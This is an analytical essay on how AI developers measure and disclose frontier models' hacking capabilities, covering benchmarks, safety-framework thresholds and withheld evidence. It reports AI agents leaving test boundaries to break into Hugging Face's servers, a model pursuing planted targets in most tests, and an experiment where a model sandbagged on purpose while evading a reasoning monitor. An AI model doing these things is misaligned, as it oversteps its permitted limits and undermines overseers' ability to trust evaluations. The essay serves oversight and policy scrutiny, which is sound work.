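Laboratories have moved closer to field conditions partly because their older tests became too easy. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then announced in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it would plan as though each new model could reach its High threshold. A model reaches High if it can build working remote zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions.

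By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag test and CVE-Bench, a set of exploitable web applications, because models had saturated them. Claude Mythos Preview had achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws in the newer ExploitBench that spring, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. OpenAI counted the best of five attempts at each flaw, so GPT-6 Astra may have failed on some attempts.

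OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of old flaws had inflated the score. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used one from 2024 that it recalled. An attacker could exploit the older flaw in a browser that still had it, but not in an up-to-date one.

To test Astra on flaws it couldn't have memorised in training, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Public vulnerability records are a sensible source for such tests because they provide a steady supply of new flaws. Astra took over V8 far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its exploits. But each set of new flaws is useful only briefly, since the next model may have read about them in training.

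Anthropic faced a similar shortage of tests for vulnerability discovery. According to Epoch AI, the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, includes a private Anthropic benchmark that may be the closest thing to an unsaturated discovery test, though it also measures exploitation. Outsiders can't run it on other companies' models.

### Real flaws as evidence for a launch

OpenAI could not use known flaws alone to show that Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest threshold. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal.

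To test this, OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system kernel. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that broke out of the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then realised that this build lacked some of the official release's defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the kernel, Astra took less than 12 hours to find several unknown flaws and use one to gain full control from an ordinary user account.

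These were laboratory evaluations on real products. They show that Astra can exploit hardened software, provided the maintainers who received the reports agree that the flaws are real. They are much less informative about how often Astra succeeds or how much work each success takes. OpenAI gives the hours but not the number of runs. Astra could use up to 64 subagents at once, so the 41 hours on the browser could represent up to about 2,600 hours of work by individual agents.

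The estimated success rate depends heavily on how many runs OpenAI made. If it made one run at each of the two targets and both succeeded, the success rate on targets like these is probably above 22% (the 95% lower bound). If it made 20 runs in all and reported the two that worked, the lower bound falls to about 2%.

The table compares what the developers disclosed about some of their evidence from real software.

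| Evidence | Attempts | Time or cost | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Mythos Preview on OpenBSD | 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | Number of unsuccessful runs not given |
| OpenAI: Astra on a browser | Not given | 41 hours, up to 64 subagents | First exploit was for a weaker build |
| OpenAI: Astra on a kernel | Not given | Under 12 hours, up to 64 subagents | Not given |
| OpenAI: Astra on 22 software components | 22 targets | Not given | 12 targets unsolved |
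| Irregular: Astra on real software and hardware | 226 challenges | About a third of Sol's cost per success | 140 challenges unsolved |

The results from Irregular, an outside tester, and from OpenAI's 22 components are the most useful for comparing models. On Irregular's 226 challenges, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. On the 22 components, which included file readers and programs that control network traffic, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. Readers can calculate success rates because the testers also reported each model's failures.

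Irregular's results also complicate OpenAI's case. Astra found serious unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's experts, however, had seen it defeat a hardened browser and a hardened kernel. Both results can be right, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and a team of subagents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. The two may also have defined "fully hardened" differently. The most demanding part of the Critical threshold is the word "many", and OpenAI's public evidence for it is mainly two targets and expert judgment. Treating Astra as Critical was still the safer choice, because wrongly judging it to be below the threshold would have left a very capable model with weaker safeguards.

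In Google DeepMind's 2025 study, Rodriguez and colleagues based their conclusions about Gemini's ability on the 50 challenges and did not cite any previously unknown flaw that the model had found in real software.

### Deciding on safeguards

A laboratory has to decide on safeguards before release, when hardly anyone outside has used the model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, instead cited internal tests and expert assessments to explain why the company did not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached it, based on benchmarks and the browser and operating system trials. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Critical model needs safeguards during development as well as at release.

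Field evidence can matter more after release. Google DeepMind compares models with the thresholds in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) mainly through its own "early warning evaluations". It also considers external evaluations and what it learns from monitoring released models, but only "as appropriate". New information about incidents may lead it to update its risk assessments and the safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release. Google does not specify what kind of outside result would require these updates.

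Google also allows weaker safeguards when field evidence shows that similar misuse has been rare. It may consider this evidence when it judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is reasonable if the record is complete and up to date, but attack records are neither, and counts from July 2026 showed little sign of the rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with test results and, "as appropriate", other evidence that it considered. That evidence can include field reports about hacking, but they can't show that a model has crossed a hacking threshold, because none exists. Anthropic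 can still act without a threshold, as it did when it restricted Mythos Preview.

Meta's first threshold, the automated compromise of a well-defended company-sized network, would be easier to check with field evidence. One fully logged intrusion of that kind, carried out by a Meta model without human help, would show that the model had reached the threshold.

The companies promise little about matching the effort that attackers put into elicitation. Google aims to use "appropriate scaffolding" and computing power to estimate what others are likely to build with its models. It acknowledges that other actors may put "significantly more effort" into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations should be conservative. But this passage is in a note about AI research, where Google thinks nobody is likely to try harder than Google. In hacking, outsiders often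 try harder, as XBOW did with GPT-5. Anthropic promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk but sets no standard for how much is enough. OpenAI tried several elicitation methods on Astra and describes its results as a lower bound.

Laboratories could more usefully promise to repeat a test whenever an outside team gets a much higher score from the same model. They could set the threshold in advance, for example at twice their own success rate on comparable tasks, and publish the new result within a month.

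Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, criticise this kind of vagueness across the industry. They scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The reviewers found that phrases such as "as appropriate" were common and that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Several frameworks have changed since then, but the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes a similar complaint about Google's April 2026 version, calling it an improvement that still relies on internal judgment.

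California law may encourage developers to word their frameworks vaguely. Stelling and colleagues note that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promised to revise its conclusions in response to outside results could be fined for failing to do so, but a violation would be hard to prove if it had promised only to consider them "as appropriate". Developers have a fair reason to want some flexibility, since a rule written around capture-the-flag scores in 2025 would have been useless a year later.

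### When a test reached a real company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking the ExploitGym test broke into servers at Hugging Face. It was one of several cases that year in which models under test entered real companies' systems. Although unplanned, these cases are unusually good evidence that the models could break into real systems. The developer knows which model it was running and can check the logs to see whether a person helped, and the targets were real companies instead of simulations with planted weaknesses.

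One break-in is not enough to estimate how often a model would succeed. OpenAI would also have to report how many runs gave the model the same opportunity, and in how many of those it tried to leave the test.

The break-in also showed how unrealistic the test's boundaries were. The agents found it easier to go outside the limits the testers had set than to solve the problem. ExploitGym scores don't count this, so a model could score low and still be dangerous on a real network.

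According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, isolated its test systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also plans to revise the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the Hugging Face case and Astra's early test results, so an event outside a laboratory did affect safeguards.

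OpenAI also used the break-in to check its safeguards and design a new test. Its retrospective testing suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. For the new test, it took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. Without those safeguards, Sol went after the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's announcement does not give the number of tests, so readers can't work out an upper bound on Astra's rate. Astra might also have recognised the set-up as a test.

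Making tests safer can make them less realistic. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version of ExploitGym that keeps the model offline and stops it from installing software during a run. These limits reduce cheating and make escape harder, but real attackers can download whatever tools they need. A laboratory could keep the model offline and give it a large library of tools, though the library would lack anything that appeared after it was made.

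### Correcting an earlier judgment

The Hugging Face case raises the question of whether OpenAI should have changed its rating of its existing models. In its August notice, the company wrote that it had assessed previous models, including Sol, as High and not Critical, and it mentioned the break-in only to say that Astra had played no part. The rating may well be right, because Critical requires success against hardened targets and one company's servers may not qualify. But OpenAI could have strengthened its case by explaining why the break-in did not change the rating.

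OpenAI published a correction to another result because of a faulty grader, not because of field evidence. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines. OpenAI used the benchmark's public grader for Sol, then discovered that the grader could not reliably determine whether a model had triggered the intended flaw. For the Astra system card, OpenAI added an AI agent that examines the cause of each crash. It also reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

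A correction based on field results could work in much the same way. After XBOW's success with GPT-5, for example, OpenAI could rerun its original tests with a similar scaffold, publish the old and new scores together and say whether its judgment about the threshold still held. When OpenAI began to plan for High models in December 2025, it cited the rise in its own test scores as its evidence.

Anthropic came closer with its figures on severity ratings. Readers could see from the larger set of reviews it published in May 2026 that its April figure for how often experts agreed with Mythos Preview had been too optimistic. However, these figures measure how well the model judges flaws, not whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

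Anthropic's policy does not require it to routinely check its old capability judgments. Each Risk Report must cover changes in safeguards, missed goals and past decisions to use certain models internally. Anthropic must also consider whether new information makes those decisions look unreasonable. It could extend the same rule to capability judgments by listing each earlier conclusion that a model could not do something, along with any later evidence that it could.

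Such checks are becoming more important because models may be able to hide their abilities during tests. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried this in secret. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that its real scores are false. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a model does worse only when it recognises a test, what customers achieve with it may be the first sign that its score was too low.

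### What laboratories withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence private. OpenAI did not name the browser and operating system that Astra compromised or publish details of the exploits, because some users may not yet have a fix and the information would help attackers. OpenAI also keeps a fuller report on its safeguards private, since describing how they work could help someone get around them.

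Anthropic's policy allows it to remove material from Risk Reports to comply with the law or a contract, protect trade secrets, prevent harm or protect people's privacy. These reasons often apply to field evidence. A partner may not want to make public how many flaws a model found in its products, and misuse logs may contain a victim's data. Anthropic promises to say when it has removed material and to try to give a brief reason.

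Critics have objected that outsiders have to trust the company. Schneier made this complaint about Mythos Preview, and VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had missed its own deadlines for disclosing flaws. Anthropic's hashes of unpublished reports answer only part of this objection.

Most of the missing numbers are not dangerous to publish, and this is the strongest reply to the developers. The number of runs Astra needed does not reveal where the flaw is, though a browser's name may help an attacker. OpenAI has already published the hours, so adding the runs, the cost and the failures would give attackers little more. A company might worry that a very low price would encourage criminals, or that competitors would learn about its efficiency. It could still publish a range, such as 10 to 20 runs at $1,000 to $5,000 each, which would be enough to estimate a rough success rate. Privacy is a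 better reason to withhold individual logs than to withhold totals.

Independent reviewers could check the evidence that must stay secret. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers would see almost the whole Risk Report, including material removed for public safety, and would publish their disagreements. Google aims to share relevant information, which may include test results, with governments if a model crosses a threshold and poses a serious risk that Google has not dealt with. Both arrangements leave gaps for hacking. Anthropic must commission a full review when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It must also arrange an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, though that review may be private or cover only part of a report. Anthropic briefs the Trust on risks, and the Trust approves the choice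 of reviewers. Anthropic could therefore redact most of the evidence about a model that had become far better at hacking, and would not have to arrange an outside review unless the Trust asked for one.
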